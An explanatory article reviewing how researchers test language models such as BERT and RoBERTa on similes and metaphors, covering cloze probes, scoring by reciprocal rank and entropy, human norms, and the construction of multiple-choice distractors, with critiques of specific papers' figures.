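# Testing language models on figurative language: what cloze and multiple-choice probes show about understanding

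## Similes, masked words and tests of interpretation

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in text. Such programs learn from enormous collections of writing, much of it figurative, as when people call a lawyer a shark or say that a colleague is as busy as a bee. Around 2021 researchers began to ask how well the new generation of language models handles remarks like these. One common test uses similes, which openly compare two unlike things, usually with "like" or "as". The researcher hides one word of a simile and checks what the model puts in the gap, either from its whole vocabulary or from a short list of options. Wilson Taylor proposed this gap-filling exercise in 1953, under the name "cloze", as a way to measure how readable a text is.

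### The parts of a simile

*Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "The old lady walks as slow as a snail". The old lady is the topic, the thing being described, and the snail is the vehicle, the thing she is compared to. "Slow" is the property they share, and "as ... as" is the comparator, the wording that marks the sentence as a comparison. A simile that states its property is closed. Without the property ("The old lady walks like a snail"), the simile is open, and the reader has to infer "slow". A tester who hides "slow" in the closed version therefore gets something close to an open simile and also knows which word the original writer chose.

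Other papers use different terms for these parts. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Simile Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models*, call the topic the "tenor" and the property the "attribute". Linguists often call the topic the "target" and the vehicle the "source", but He and colleagues call the topic the "source" and the vehicle the "target".

"As slow as a snail" is a simile, while "Max is as tall as Mortimer" is a plain comparison. Israel, Harding and Tobin (2004), in *On Simile*, point out that the plain comparison leaves open whether Mortimer is tall or short. In a simile, the vehicle (here the snail) normally has to be an extreme case of the property. "As clear as glass" works because glass is about as clear as things get, but "as sweet as a carrot" doesn't work because carrots aren't very sweet. Ironic similes such as "clear as mud" break this rule on purpose.

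A metaphor leaves out the comparator, as in "the lawyer is a shark". Adding "like" to this example barely changes its meaning, but Israel and colleagues show that many metaphors and similes can't be converted into each other this way. "Her argument was somewhat murky" is an ordinary metaphor with no natural simile to match it. Conversely, Flannery O'Connor's description of windshield wipers that clatter "like two idiots clapping in church" doesn't work as a metaphor saying that the wipers were two idiots. Similes have to name both things and mark the comparison, whereas a metaphor can be a single adjective. This makes similes convenient test material, since a tester can find them by their comparator and knows which word to hide.

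Some metaphors are conventional, meaning they are in common use, such as "An opportunity is a doorway." Others are novel, such as "Mind is a kitchen." The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner proposed that people first understand every new metaphor as a comparison, and that the vehicle acquires a second, abstract sense only with repeated use. In their experiments, people preferred novel figures as similes and understood them faster in that form. Haught, in *A Tale of Two Tropes*, objects that the novel examples were also less apt than the conventional ones, so the experiments didn't separate the effect of novelty from that of aptness. Haught's four experiments found novel figures that work better as metaphors than as similes. The distinction also matters for language models, because a conventional figure has probably appeared in the training text many times, while a novel one may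 never have appeared.

### Ortony's idea about salience

The snail lends its slowness to the old lady, and turning the sentence round ("the snail is like an old lady") gives something quite different. The psychologist Andrew Ortony explained this in 1979 by an imbalance in salience, by which he meant how prominent an attribute is in people's idea of a thing. In a good simile the shared property is prominent in the vehicle and faint in the topic. Ortony, Vondruska and colleagues (1985), in *Salience, Similes, and the Asymmetry of Similarity*, give the example of an insult. "An insult is like a razor" makes sense because cutting is what razors are for. A sheet of paper can cut too, and it hurts, but "an insult is like a sheet of paper" is close to incomprehensible, because cutting is so far down the list of what people associate with paper. They put the idea as a formula, where T and V are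 the attributes of topic and vehicle:

similarity(T, V) = θ · f_V(T ∩ V) − α · f(T − V) − β · f(V − T)

Shared attributes add to the similarity of the two things, attributes that belong to only one of them subtract from it, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. The subscript on the first f means that shared attributes count according to their salience *in the vehicle*. Sermons are like sleeping pills because causing drowsiness is nearly all there is to a sleeping pill. Swapping the two lowers the similarity, because drowsiness then counts only as much as it matters to sermons.

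Part of Ortony's idea has decent evidence behind it. Ortony and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which people read the shared property of a metaphor and then named things that have it. They named the vehicle about twice as often as the topic. But the idea does less well at separating figurative from literal speech. Haught argues that any informative comparison, even a literal one, must attach a prominent attribute of one thing to something for which it isn't yet prominent. *An Investigation of the Similarity and Contrast Models*, a later experimental test, found that greater imbalance made comparisons more metaphorical but also made people rate them as worse metaphors. The idea is still useful for testing models because it predicts that "snail" should be a much better clue to a hidden "slow" than "old lady" is. A tester can check this by deleting one or the other.

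### Masked models and left-to-right models

The first simile tests used masked language models, chiefly BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, describe how BERT learns. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. It replaces 80% of those with a special mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% alone. The model then has to recover the originals, using the text on both sides. For each hidden position it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, about 30,000 of them, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

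P(w) = exp(score of w) ÷ sum of exp(score of w′) over every entry w′ in the vocabulary

A tester can give BERT the sentence "The old lady walks as ___ as a snail", with the mask marker in the gap, and read off the probability of "slow", "quick" or anything else. This needs no extra training, because BERT was trained to fill gaps.

GPT-3, Llama and the models behind today's chatbots work from left to right. They predict each word from the words before it only, and this gives a direct way to score a whole sentence. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given everything before it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, set out. In practice programs add logarithms, since a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store:

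log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + ...

A left-to-right model can't use the word "snail" to fill the gap in "The old lady walks as ___ as a snail", because the word comes after the gap. The tester can instead write out the full sentence once with "slow" and once with "quick", and compare the probabilities the model gives them. But this comparison mixes two quantities. The first is how likely "slow" or "quick" is after "The old lady walks as", which doesn't depend on the snail. The second is how likely "snail" is after "as slow as a" or "as quick as a", and only this one involves the simile.

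Masked models have the opposite problem, since they fill gaps easily but have no built-in way to score a sentence. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) masked each token in turn, took the log probability of the missing token given all the others, and added up the results. The nine-word snail sentence would need nine masked copies, or more if the vocabulary breaks a word into pieces. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "souvenir" and splits it into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess when the other two are in view, so a rare word ends up with far too high a score. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fix this by also masking the later pieces of the same word. On a large set of paired sentences that test grammar, their change raised the accuracy of the large RoBERTa from 86.5% to 87.5%. That is a small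 effect, though the pairs are tightly matched to begin with. Their method doesn't stop synonyms from splitting the probability between them, so "computer" scores lower than it might because "laptop" would fit as well.

### What "probe" means here

Researchers use the word "probe" for two different procedures, both listed in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (2022). In the simile tests, a probe is a sentence with a gap, and the result is the model's prediction for that gap. *MALAMUTE* (2024), a set of such probes on school subjects, gives the standard example, "Dante was born in" followed by a gap. Researchers usually treat the score as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a model that misses the answer under one wording may find it under another. This reasoning is sound for Dante's birthplace. It also explains why a wrong answer on a simile doesn't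 prove ignorance, but it doesn't show that the comparison played any part in a correct answer.

The other kind of probe is a small classifier. A researcher runs text through the language model, records the numbers it computes internally, and trains a simpler program to predict some feature of the text from them, such as each word's part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's weaknesses. The classifier may memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy shows little about the language model. Even if it does not, its success does not show whether the model uses the information.

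One way to address that last worry is to change a model's internal state and see how its output changes. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) ran a model on "The wit is dry", copied its internal state at one position and layer into a run on "The skin is dry", and measured how far the model's label moved from "literal" towards "metaphoric". Much of the effect came from the state at the full stop ending the sentence. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, swapping 16 dimensions of that state flipped the label in about 80% of new examples. So these models hold a usable signal for whether a sentence is metaphorical, but this doesn't show whether they get the metaphor's meaning right.

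### Four things a test might measure

Li and colleagues keep the two apart as identification (is this a metaphor?) and interpretation (what does it mean?), and their scores show why. On sentences such as "The book is a puzzle", Llama 3.1 70B labelled 90.5% correctly as literal or metaphoric, and 86.2% of its judgements were right when it had to say whether a paraphrase fitted. Mistral 7B managed 64.5% on the labels and 76.5% on the paraphrases, so it did better at the task that sounds harder. (All the models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, well behind the best of late 2026.)

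Interpretation can be divided further. A model that fills the gap in the snail sentence with "slow" could have reached that answer in at least three ways, and there is a fourth ability that filling the gap doesn't test.

The model may have property knowledge, here the fact that snails are slow. A tester can check for this without a comparison by asking for the missing word in "Snails are very ___". Chen and colleagues in effect do this when they fill in the property of a simile. They average a model's predictions over several templates, some of which state only that the vehicle is very something. Predictions from those templates don't depend on the simile's topic, here the old lady.

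A model can also complete a simile by recalling the phrase. "Slow as a snail" is a stock expression, like "busy as a bee" or "old as the hills", and a model that has seen it often enough can complete it the way people complete a proverb. Some of these phrases don't make much sense as comparisons; Israel and colleagues attribute "cool as a cucumber" and "dead as a doornail" largely to their sound. Phrase recall and property knowledge are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same word. They lead to different words in "as ___ as mud", where someone going by what mud is like would say "thick" or "brown", and only someone who remembers the ironic phrase would say "clear".

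What most people would call understanding a simile begins with choosing the property that fits the topic and the sentence. Snails are both slimy and slow, but if an old lady walks like a snail, the word "walks" points to slowness. Haught gives the examples "Some lawyers are snakes," which is about character, and "Some roads are snakes," which is about shape. Both use the same vehicle, so a reader can't interpret them both from one fact about snakes or one familiar phrase. A comparison may also have several correct readings within a single sentence, which makes answers hard to mark.

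Readers also make further inferences once they understand a simile. As He and colleagues observe, "the lawyer is like a shark" expresses an unfavourable view of the lawyer even though every word in it is neutral. Someone who hears that the old lady walks like a snail will allow her extra time to cross the road. Asking a model to fill in the masked word "slow" can't test these inferences, because the answer only identifies the property. Testing them requires a second sentence and a question about whether it follows from the first.

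*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another when a metaphor affects the answer. Word overlap between the two sentences, and their length, influenced the scores more than the metaphors did, and the smaller models performed almost at random until the prompt included worked examples. A model that relies on shared words can answer a fair number of such questions correctly without knowing the relevant properties, remembering the phrase or interpreting the metaphor.

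## Letting the model fill the blank

Letting the model fill the blank freely removes that shortcut, because there is no second sentence whose words could overlap with the first. Chen and colleagues built a thorough early version of this test for similes, and their results show how hard the answers are to score.

Each simile is a triple of topic, property and vehicle, such as (love, thorny, rose). If the property is missing, BERT has to interpret the comparison, and if the vehicle is missing, it has to come up with something thorny to compare love to. In both cases, the tester writes a sentence around the two remaining words and ranks BERT's guesses for the third by probability.

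### Twelve sentence patterns

BERT's predictions depend on how the tester words that sentence, so Chen and colleagues wrote twelve patterns. Here they are with "anger", "hot" and "fire" filled in.

| Parts that the pattern connects | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Topic, property and vehicle | The anger is as hot as fire. / Fire is very hot, so as anger. / Anger is like fire, because they are both hot. |
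| Vehicle and property | The hot fire. / Fire is very hot. / Fire is hot. |
| Topic and property | The hot anger. / Anger is very hot. / Anger is hot. |
| Topic and vehicle | Anger is similar to fire. / Anger is like fire. / Anger and fire are alike. |

The patterns in the last row have no place for a property, which leaves nine for interpretation. To combine n of them, Chen and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities that a candidate word w gets:

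score(w) = [log P₁(w) + log P₂(w) + ... + log Pₙ(w)] ÷ n

Averaging logarithms favours words that are reasonably likely under every pattern. A word with probability 0.1 under one pattern and 0.001 under another ties with a word that has 0.01 under both, whereas a plain average would score the first word about five times higher. This suits similes, since the shared property should fit both the topic and the vehicle. Chen and colleagues also scored the possible combinations of patterns on 533 training examples and kept the best one.

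### The pull of common words

When Chen and colleagues used only the "as ___ as" pattern, "good" was among BERT's first 15 guesses for 72.37% of the test cases, which matches 55 of the 76 topic–vehicle pairs. This happens because BERT's training rewards it for giving high probability to words that are often the missing one, and common words often are. "Good" also fits almost any topic, so it is rarely absurd, but it conveys almost nothing about anger or fire.

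Chen and colleagues tried to fix this with extra training. From a large collection of books they took 98,000 sentences in which an adjective describes a noun, and they hid the adjective or the noun instead of a random word. They hid no word more than five times, so that "good" could not dominate. After three passes through these sentences, "good" appeared among the first 15 guesses for only one of the 76 test pairs (1.32%). Distinct words made up 49.2% of the top-five guesses, up from 26.3%. But the extra sentences contain no particular information about similes, and BERT's guesses matched people's answers slightly less often afterwards.

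### Anger, fire and three right answers

Those human answers came from norms, the psychologists' term for a collection of typical responses. Carlos Roncero and Roberto de Almeida published these norms in 2015 for 84 pairs of topic and vehicle. According to *Meta4meaning*, a paper by Xiao, Alnajjar and colleagues on an earlier system for interpreting metaphors, twenty people read sentences such as "alcohol is a crutch" and listed up to three properties that the vehicle expresses about the topic. For this example, five people wrote "helpful", four "dependable" and three "addictive".

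For anger and fire, eight people gave "dangerous", eight gave "hot" and five gave "red". "Dangerous" is about what anger leads to, "hot" about how it feels, and "red" perhaps about the angry person's face. All three readings are reasonable, so a tester has to decide which ones to count.

The usual score for a ranked list of guesses is the reciprocal rank, one divided by the position of the right answer. A right answer in first place scores 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1. The mean reciprocal rank averages this over all test items. In an invented example, a model's five best guesses for "anger is as ___ as fire" are, in order, red, bright, unsafe, hot and dangerous.

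| Marking rule | Guess that earns the credit | Position | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "dangerous" is right | dangerous | 5 | 0.20 |
| Only "hot" is right | hot | 4 | 0.25 |
| Only "red" is right | red | 1 | 1.00 |
| Any of the three is right | red | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Dangerous" or a synonym is right | unsafe | 3 | 0.33 |

With a single-answer key, the same list scores anywhere from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on which answer the tester picked. Accepting a set of answers avoids this but is lenient, because "red" alone is enough for full marks even if everything else on the list is nonsense. The synonym rule depends on the quality of the dictionary used. Bar, Dershowitz and Dankin (2020), in *Metaphor Interpretation Using Word Embeddings*, tested their own system on the same norms and took synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Chen and colleagues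 adopted this rule.

They also kept only the properties that at least five people had given, and made each one a separate test item, which produced 145 items from the 76 pairs. Anger and fire account for three items, which share the same two nouns but have different right answers. A model can rank only one word first, so even a perfect ranking averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.61, on those three. The pairs have between one and four answers each, so the highest possible score on the whole test is about 0.76, unless one guess counts as a synonym of two answers. Readers who assume the maximum is 1 will underestimate how well a model did.

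### Interpretive diversity

Some similes have many readings and others have very few, a difference that psychologists call interpretive diversity. Reid, Al-Azary and Katz (2020), in *Metaphors*, give "a zebra is a piano" as an example of low diversity, since nearly everyone will think of black and white. Their example of high diversity is "time is money", which might mean that time is valuable, limited, or in need of careful management, with no single reading dominating.

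The usual measure is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of all responses that went to property x. In an example from Reid and colleagues, five people call music "soothing" when they read "music is medicine", three say "healing" and two say "enjoyable". The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so H is 1.49. If everyone had given the same answer, H would be zero. For anger and fire, the three main answers, counted on their own, give an H of 1.55. The maximum for three answers is 1.58, so these readers were split almost evenly.

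Qadir, Riloff and Walker (2016), in *Automatically Inferring Implicit Properties in Similes*, checked whether diverse similes are harder for a computer. Their system, which predates BERT, gathers candidate words from dictionaries, from phrases such as "ripe tomato" and from other word statistics, then ranks them by how well they fit both the vehicle and the verb. They collected open similes from Twitter, where 92% of similes leave the property unstated, and asked seven people for up to two properties each. They merged synonyms before computing the entropy, so that "rough" and "scratchy" count as one answer for a throat that feels like sandpaper, and then sorted 641 similes into three groups.

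| Interpretive diversity | Example | Mean reciprocal rank | Acceptable word in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A person acts like a mom | 0.31 | 15% |
| Medium | A girl is like a butterfly | 0.40 | 26% |
| Low | A throat feels like sandpaper | 0.50 | 37% |

The system did worse on similes that people interpreted in many different ways, even though it could earn credit with any of their answers. For example, people described the person who acts like a mom as bossy, loving, strict, protective and annoying, among other things. Qadir and colleagues suggest that when people agree on one or two properties, those words have a stronger statistical tie to the parts of the simile, so a program can find them more easily. If that is right, low scores on diverse similes partly reflect weaker statistical ties in ordinary text.

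In the same study, the system's scores also depended on the marking rule. When Qadir and colleagues accepted WordNet synonyms, and words that WordNet lists as similar, the system's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.33 to 0.41 and the share of similes with an acceptable word in first place rose from 21% to 27%, even though its guesses were the same.

### What BERT scored on the 145 items

With the plain "as ___ as" pattern, BERT reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.266. The other score Chen and colleagues report is recall at K, the share of expected words that appear among the first K guesses. BERT's recall was 0.338 at 5 and 0.641 at 50, so 49 of the 145 expected words were in its first five guesses and 93 were in its first fifty.

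The formula for recall printed in the paper doesn't match this description. It divides the number of correct guesses by K, which gives the share of guesses that are correct, usually called precision. At K = 50, an item with one right word could then score at most 1/50, or 0.02, barring synonyms, so a reported score of 0.641 would be impossible. The reported figures are also all whole numbers of items divided by 145, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the results.

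The extra training lowered the mean reciprocal rank to 0.245, and also averaging all nine patterns lowered it to 0.241. Only the searched combination of patterns beat plain BERT, scoring 0.270 and placing six more expected words in the first five guesses. Even that small gain may overstate how well the method works. The 145 test items are all the answers that five or more people gave, so the 533 training examples are most likely the rarer answers to the same pairs. In that case, Chen and colleagues chose their patterns using the same topics and vehicles they tested.

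They conclude that BERT beats the older systems, but their table gives the system of Bar and colleagues a mean reciprocal rank of 0.312, above every version of BERT. The table also gives that system a recall at 5 of only 0.198. If each of the 145 items counted once, the recall values in that row would limit the mean reciprocal rank to about 0.23, so the two measures can't come from the same count. The 0.312 probably comes from crediting the first acceptable word for each pair, which is an easier standard. The comparison with Xiao and colleagues instead favors BERT, because they accepted a guess only if it shared a word stem with a human answer, and had no synonym rule.

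Chen and colleagues also had three people rate the completed similes as 0 (unacceptable), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (acceptable and creative). Plain BERT's top five guesses averaged 0.411 and the full method's averaged 0.496, so a typical guess was still closer to unacceptable than to acceptable. The extra training alone raised the average to 0.471, although the paper's text says the human ratings fell. The same training produced fewer of the words expected from the norms, so the two measures disagreed. For example, "Anger is as burning as fire" got a 2, though "burning" isn't among the three main answers in the norms. The judges also made mistakes, such as giving 0 to a simile that called typewriters as obsolete as dinosaurs.

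The gap between matching the expected word and giving a good answer widens when the vehicle is the hidden word. Chen and colleagues' best method put the expected vehicle in its first five guesses only 12.4% of the time, against 37.9% for properties, but the judges rated its vehicles 1.123 on average, more than twice the rating for properties. Matching the expected word is a poorer test of quality when the blank allows more answers, as with clouds, which can be as soft as cotton, silk or a towel.

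### How much the vehicle does alone

The search over patterns selected a pair, the full simile "The anger is as ___ as fire" and the sentence "Fire is very ___", which doesn't mention anger. Chen and colleagues take this as support for Ortony's view that the shared property is prominent in the vehicle. The pairing also means that part of the best method's score comes from a sentence with no comparison, which tests only whether BERT can supply a typical property of fire.

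The comparison is still useful. No single pattern was among the 25 best combinations, so "Fire is very ___" did worse alone than together with the full simile. But the margins are small. On the training examples, the best pair scored 0.100, and a mixture of six patterns, including one with only the topic, scored 0.095.

Qadir and colleagues found a similar imbalance between the vehicle and the verb. The best 30 candidates drawn from the vehicle included an acceptable property for 86% of similes, compared with 10% for the verb, partly because the system skipped forms of "be" and "feel", which made up most of the verbs. The verb was more useful for choosing among candidates. In "dad drives like a turtle", the candidates from "turtle" include "green", "slow" and "endangered", and "drives" makes "slow" the most likely. This choice matters most for testing whether a model interprets similes, and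 a blank that can be filled from the vehicle alone barely tests it.

### Blanks in ordinary sentences

These problems had already appeared in tests of literal language. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT on sentences that psychologists had written for experiments on people. In one of them, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that ___. On average, 74% of people complete these items with the expected word, here "lipstick". The larger of two BERT models ranked the expected word first in 35.3% of cases and among its top five guesses in 52.9%. When Ettinger compared the expected word only with two alternatives, here "mascara" and "bracelet", it was the most probable in 79.4% of cases. The score more than doubled because the other words in the vocabulary no longer counted.

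Ettinger also tested sentences such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___", for which people give more varied answers. Here too, BERT did better when people agreed more. Its first five guesses included the most popular human answer 28.0% of the time where people agreed least and 52.9% where they agreed most.

A correct word can also come from less than the whole sentence. Ettinger scrambled the word order of the first sentence in the lipstick-type items, and the larger model still got 17.4% of them right with its first guess, about half its normal rate. Words like "touchdown" are enough to suggest "football" in any order. In another test BERT always had the right category among its first five guesses for sentences such as "A robin is a ___". When Ettinger added "not", it went on preferring "bird" to "tree" every time, so its correct answers to the positive sentences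 may have rested on the association between robins and birds. (BERT dates from 2018, and its blindness to "not" is no guide to the models of 2026.)

Similes depend on knowledge about the vehicle, so it matters whether a blank can draw out that knowledge. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, used eleven patterns to test BERT on 509 nouns for which people had listed typical properties. They counted a noun as correct if any listed adjective appeared in BERT's first ten guesses. The best pattern, "most balloons are ___", succeeded for 287 nouns, or 56.4%. Some patterns with singular nouns did worse than listing the words that most often stand before the noun in a huge body of text.

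Some of these failures come from an incomplete answer key. For mittens, people had listed "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT offered "white", "thick" and "short", which can also describe mittens. When Apidianaki and Garí Soler asked two linguistics graduates to judge the guesses for 90 nouns, the two agreed only moderately on what counts as a property of a thing (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The training text also contributes to the failures, because people seldom write down facts that everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow.

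Apidianaki and Garí Soler then tried the other kind of probe, a small classifier that reads BERT's internal numbers. It had to decide whether an adjective names a typical property of a noun, as "healthy" does for bananas. It was right 65.8% of the time on a test where half the answers were yes, and further training of BERT itself raised this to 69.7%. None of the test adjectives had appeared in the training examples, so the classifier couldn't have just learnt that "small" is usually typical. BERT therefore held some knowledge that the blanks failed to bring out, though not much, and the classifier's success doesn't show that BERT uses it when filling a gap.

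### Reading a wrong answer

When BERT doesn't produce "dangerous" for anger and fire, it has ranked that word low in that sentence. BERT may lack the relevant knowledge, but it may also have ranked "hot" higher, ranked "good" above better words, or split its probability among synonyms, or it might have done better with a different pattern. Testing several patterns and accepting several answers rules out some of these explanations. Looking at the words the model did produce also helps to explain the failure. One completion that Chen and colleagues list is "time is as quick as a snail", which would be wrong by any set of norms or dictionary of synonyms. That completion is far better evidence that the model failed to interpret the simile than the absence of any one expected word.

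Human judges have to evaluate these guesses, which is slow, and their judgments are sometimes odd, as with the typewriters. He and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving the model a short list of options with only one right answer.

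## Building a multiple-choice test for similes

He and colleagues chose fixed options because a topic and a vehicle can share several properties, as anger and fire do. The model gets four words, only one of which is meant to be right. It has to rank that word above the three wrong options, called distractors, rather than come up with the writer's word on its own.

For the claim that shared properties vary, they cite a 2005 conference paper on interpretive diversity by Utsumi and Kuwabara, although their bibliography credits it to three other people. In a follow-up, *Computational Exploration of Metaphor Comprehension Processes* (Utsumi, 2006), eighty Japanese students each read ten metaphors and listed at least three features for each. For "Life is a game", at least two students agreed on each of eight features, including "pleasant", "gambling" and "only once". The average entropy over 40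 metaphors was 3.01, about what eight equally popular answers would give. Full sentences narrow the possible readings more than these bare metaphors do.

An alternative to multiple choice is to accept several answers to a fill-in question. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, points out that such a question can have a small set of right answers, and Chen and colleagues accepted synonyms for the same reason. With fixed options, the test maker has to make sure beforehand that every distractor is wrong, but nobody has to decide afterwards whether "unsafe" counts as "dangerous".

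### Collecting the similes

He and colleagues started with closed similes because these state the property. They searched two large text collections, the British National Corpus and iWeb, for the pattern "as [adjective] as [article] [noun]" and found 1,917 sentences. They also took 875 complete similes from 1,235 quizzes about similes on Quizizz, a website where teachers write quizzes.

The search pattern also matches literal comparisons such as "as tall as the house", so three annotators judged whether each sentence was a simile and marked its parts. They agreed well on which sentences were similes, with a kappa of 0.77. The finished test has 1,633 items.

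| | Text collections | Teachers' quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences found | 1,917 | 875 |
| Items in the finished test | 775 | 858 |
| Average sentence length in words | 25.8 | 12.7 |
| Different vehicles | 522 | 250 |
| Different properties | 280 | 160 |
| Different combinations of topic, property and vehicle | 751 | 701 |

The selection process removed about 60% of the sentences from the text collections but only 2% of those from the quizzes. Most of the difference is probably due to literal comparisons, which are rarer in the quizzes because teachers writing a quiz on similes mostly write similes.

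The quiz half is repetitive. Each vehicle appears in more than three items on average, and 157 items repeat a combination of topic, property and vehicle that is already in the set. A model that has learned one stock phrase can therefore get credit for it several times. The other half has longer and more varied sentences. Both halves are closer to ordinary writing than the patterns Chen and colleagues used, such as "The anger is as hot as fire".

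He and colleagues also needed every property to be a single token, so they replaced longer properties with a synonym from WordNet or from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) describe the alternative for longer answers in *oLMpics*, a set of eight reasoning tests for masked models. The model reads the question together with each answer, and an extra component scores the pair. Researchers have to train that component first, so the result no longer shows what the model could do without further training. The single-token rule avoids this problem, but in some items the "right" answer is now a word that the writer didn't use. This matters most for stock phrases, because they are no longer stock phrases once a word changes.

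### Making the distractors

He and colleagues set two conditions for a distractor. It should be "true-negative", meaning that the sentence stops making sense with it, and "challenging", meaning that it is close in meaning to the right answer. They took these conditions from *Knowledge-Driven Distractor Generation for Cloze-Style Multiple Choice Questions* (Ren and Zhu, 2020) and from educational testing, where *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) had compared 31 guidelines with the advice in 27 textbooks and the results of 27 studies and reviews.

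Candidate distractors come from four parts of the simile: the property, the topic, the vehicle and the verb. For the property, He and colleagues looked up antonyms in WordNet and ConceptNet. For each of the other three, they collected words that commonly describe it. They took some from ConceptNet and from COMET, a model that generates everyday facts like those in ConceptNet. They also added the ten adjectives or adverbs that most often accompany the word in Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

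Two further annotators sorted the properties into seven categories, and He and colleagues print one item from each.

| Category and share of items | Sentence | Right answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities, 27.8% | My client is as ___ as a newborn lamb. | innocent | delicious, legal, guilty |
| Condition, 22.3% | The toddler was running around as ___ as a bee. | busy | yellow, idle, messy |
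| Sense, 17.2% | His anger was as ___ as a burning ember. | hot | red, cold, warm |
| Measurement, 14.2% | My new baby brother is as ___ as a button. | cute | red, tiny, hot |
| Colour, 6.8% | (A frightened man) was as ___ as a ghost. | white | holy, gay, black |
| Time, 6.6% | The old man walks as ___ as a tortoise. | slow | young, little, quick |
| Emotion, 5.3% | The boy was as ___ as a dog that lost its bone. | sad | happy, friendly, glad |

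It helps to draw distractors from several parts of the simile, as the first item shows. A model that relies on "lamb" alone might choose "delicious", and one that relies on "client" alone might choose "legal" or "guilty", the opposite of the right answer. Only "innocent" suits both. Such distractors partly fix a weakness of the free blank, which a model can often fill from the vehicle alone.

The next step doesn't always preserve this variety, because it ranks all the candidates together and keeps the top three, wherever they came from. He and colleagues put each candidate into the sentence and ran RoBERTa-large, the bigger of the two RoBERTa models, on the result. From the model's internal numbers they took two lists, one from the marker at the start of the sentence, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence, and one from the inserted word. They joined the two lists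 into one long list, u, and did the same for the sentence with the right answer, which gave v. Then they computed the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The top of this fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size, so the result is 1 when both lists have the same proportions. The three candidates with the highest values became the distractors.

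Finally, three annotators checked each distractor. He and colleagues replaced it if "more than two annotators" were uncertain whether it was wrong. Taken literally, that means all three, so a distractor that two of them doubted would have stayed. The researchers may have meant "two or more", which would be a much stricter check. They report how well the annotators agreed on what counts as a simile, but not how well they agreed on the distractors.

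### One item, worked through

To turn a gap into a multiple-choice question, Talmor and colleagues set the score of every word outside the list to minus infinity before the softmax step. The remaining probabilities then add up to one. The same result comes from dividing each option's ordinary probability by the total for all the options:

P(w | options) = P(w) ÷ [P(option 1) + P(option 2) + P(option 3) + P(option 4)]

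Here is how that might work for the client and the newborn lamb. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Word | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Probability among the four options |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.210 | not an option |
| gentle | 0.090 | not an option |
| pure | 0.070 | not an option |
| innocent | 0.060 | 0.75 |
| guilty | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| legal | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| delicious | 0.004 | 0.05 |

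If this item is a free blank and only "innocent" is accepted, the model gets no credit for its first guess and a reciprocal rank of 0.25. The model answers the multiple-choice version correctly. "Good" is no longer an option, and the model doesn't lose credit for "gentle" or "pure", which are reasonable descriptions of a lamb and a client.

The restriction also discards how likely the four options are overall. If all four were a hundred times less likely, the right-hand column would be the same. "Innocent" could rank far below hundreds of other words, and the model would still get full credit if the three distractors ranked lower. A high score therefore shows that a model can tell the right word from three particular alternatives, but the model might never produce that word by itself. Random guessing also gets 25% of the items right, compared with almost none when the blank is open.

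The choice may also have little to do with the lamb. Lawyers often say "My client is innocent," and "innocent" might score higher than "guilty" after "My client is" even without a comparison in the sentence. Researchers call this starting preference the answer prior, and restricting the list of answers doesn't remove it.

### Items with two good answers

The item with the baby brother suggests that some lists have more than one right answer. Babies and buttons are both tiny, so "My new baby brother is as tiny as a button" makes sense. Size is also a more prominent attribute of buttons than cuteness is, so "tiny" would be the better answer on Ortony's account of similes. The keyed answer is "cute" because "cute as a button" is a stock phrase. A model will therefore get this item right if it has only memorised the phrase, but may get it wrong if it works out what babies and buttons have in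 common.

The burning ember has a similar problem. A glowing ember is red as well as hot, and "red" was among the main answers in the norms for anger and fire. The fixed list of options removes one rival, "dangerous", which was another of those answers, but it keeps "red". The third distractor, "warm", is a weaker case because anger is seldom warm. But it lies on the same scale as "hot", and the guidelines of Haladyna and colleagues, as listed on a web page titled *Haladyna (2002)*, include keeping options from overlapping.

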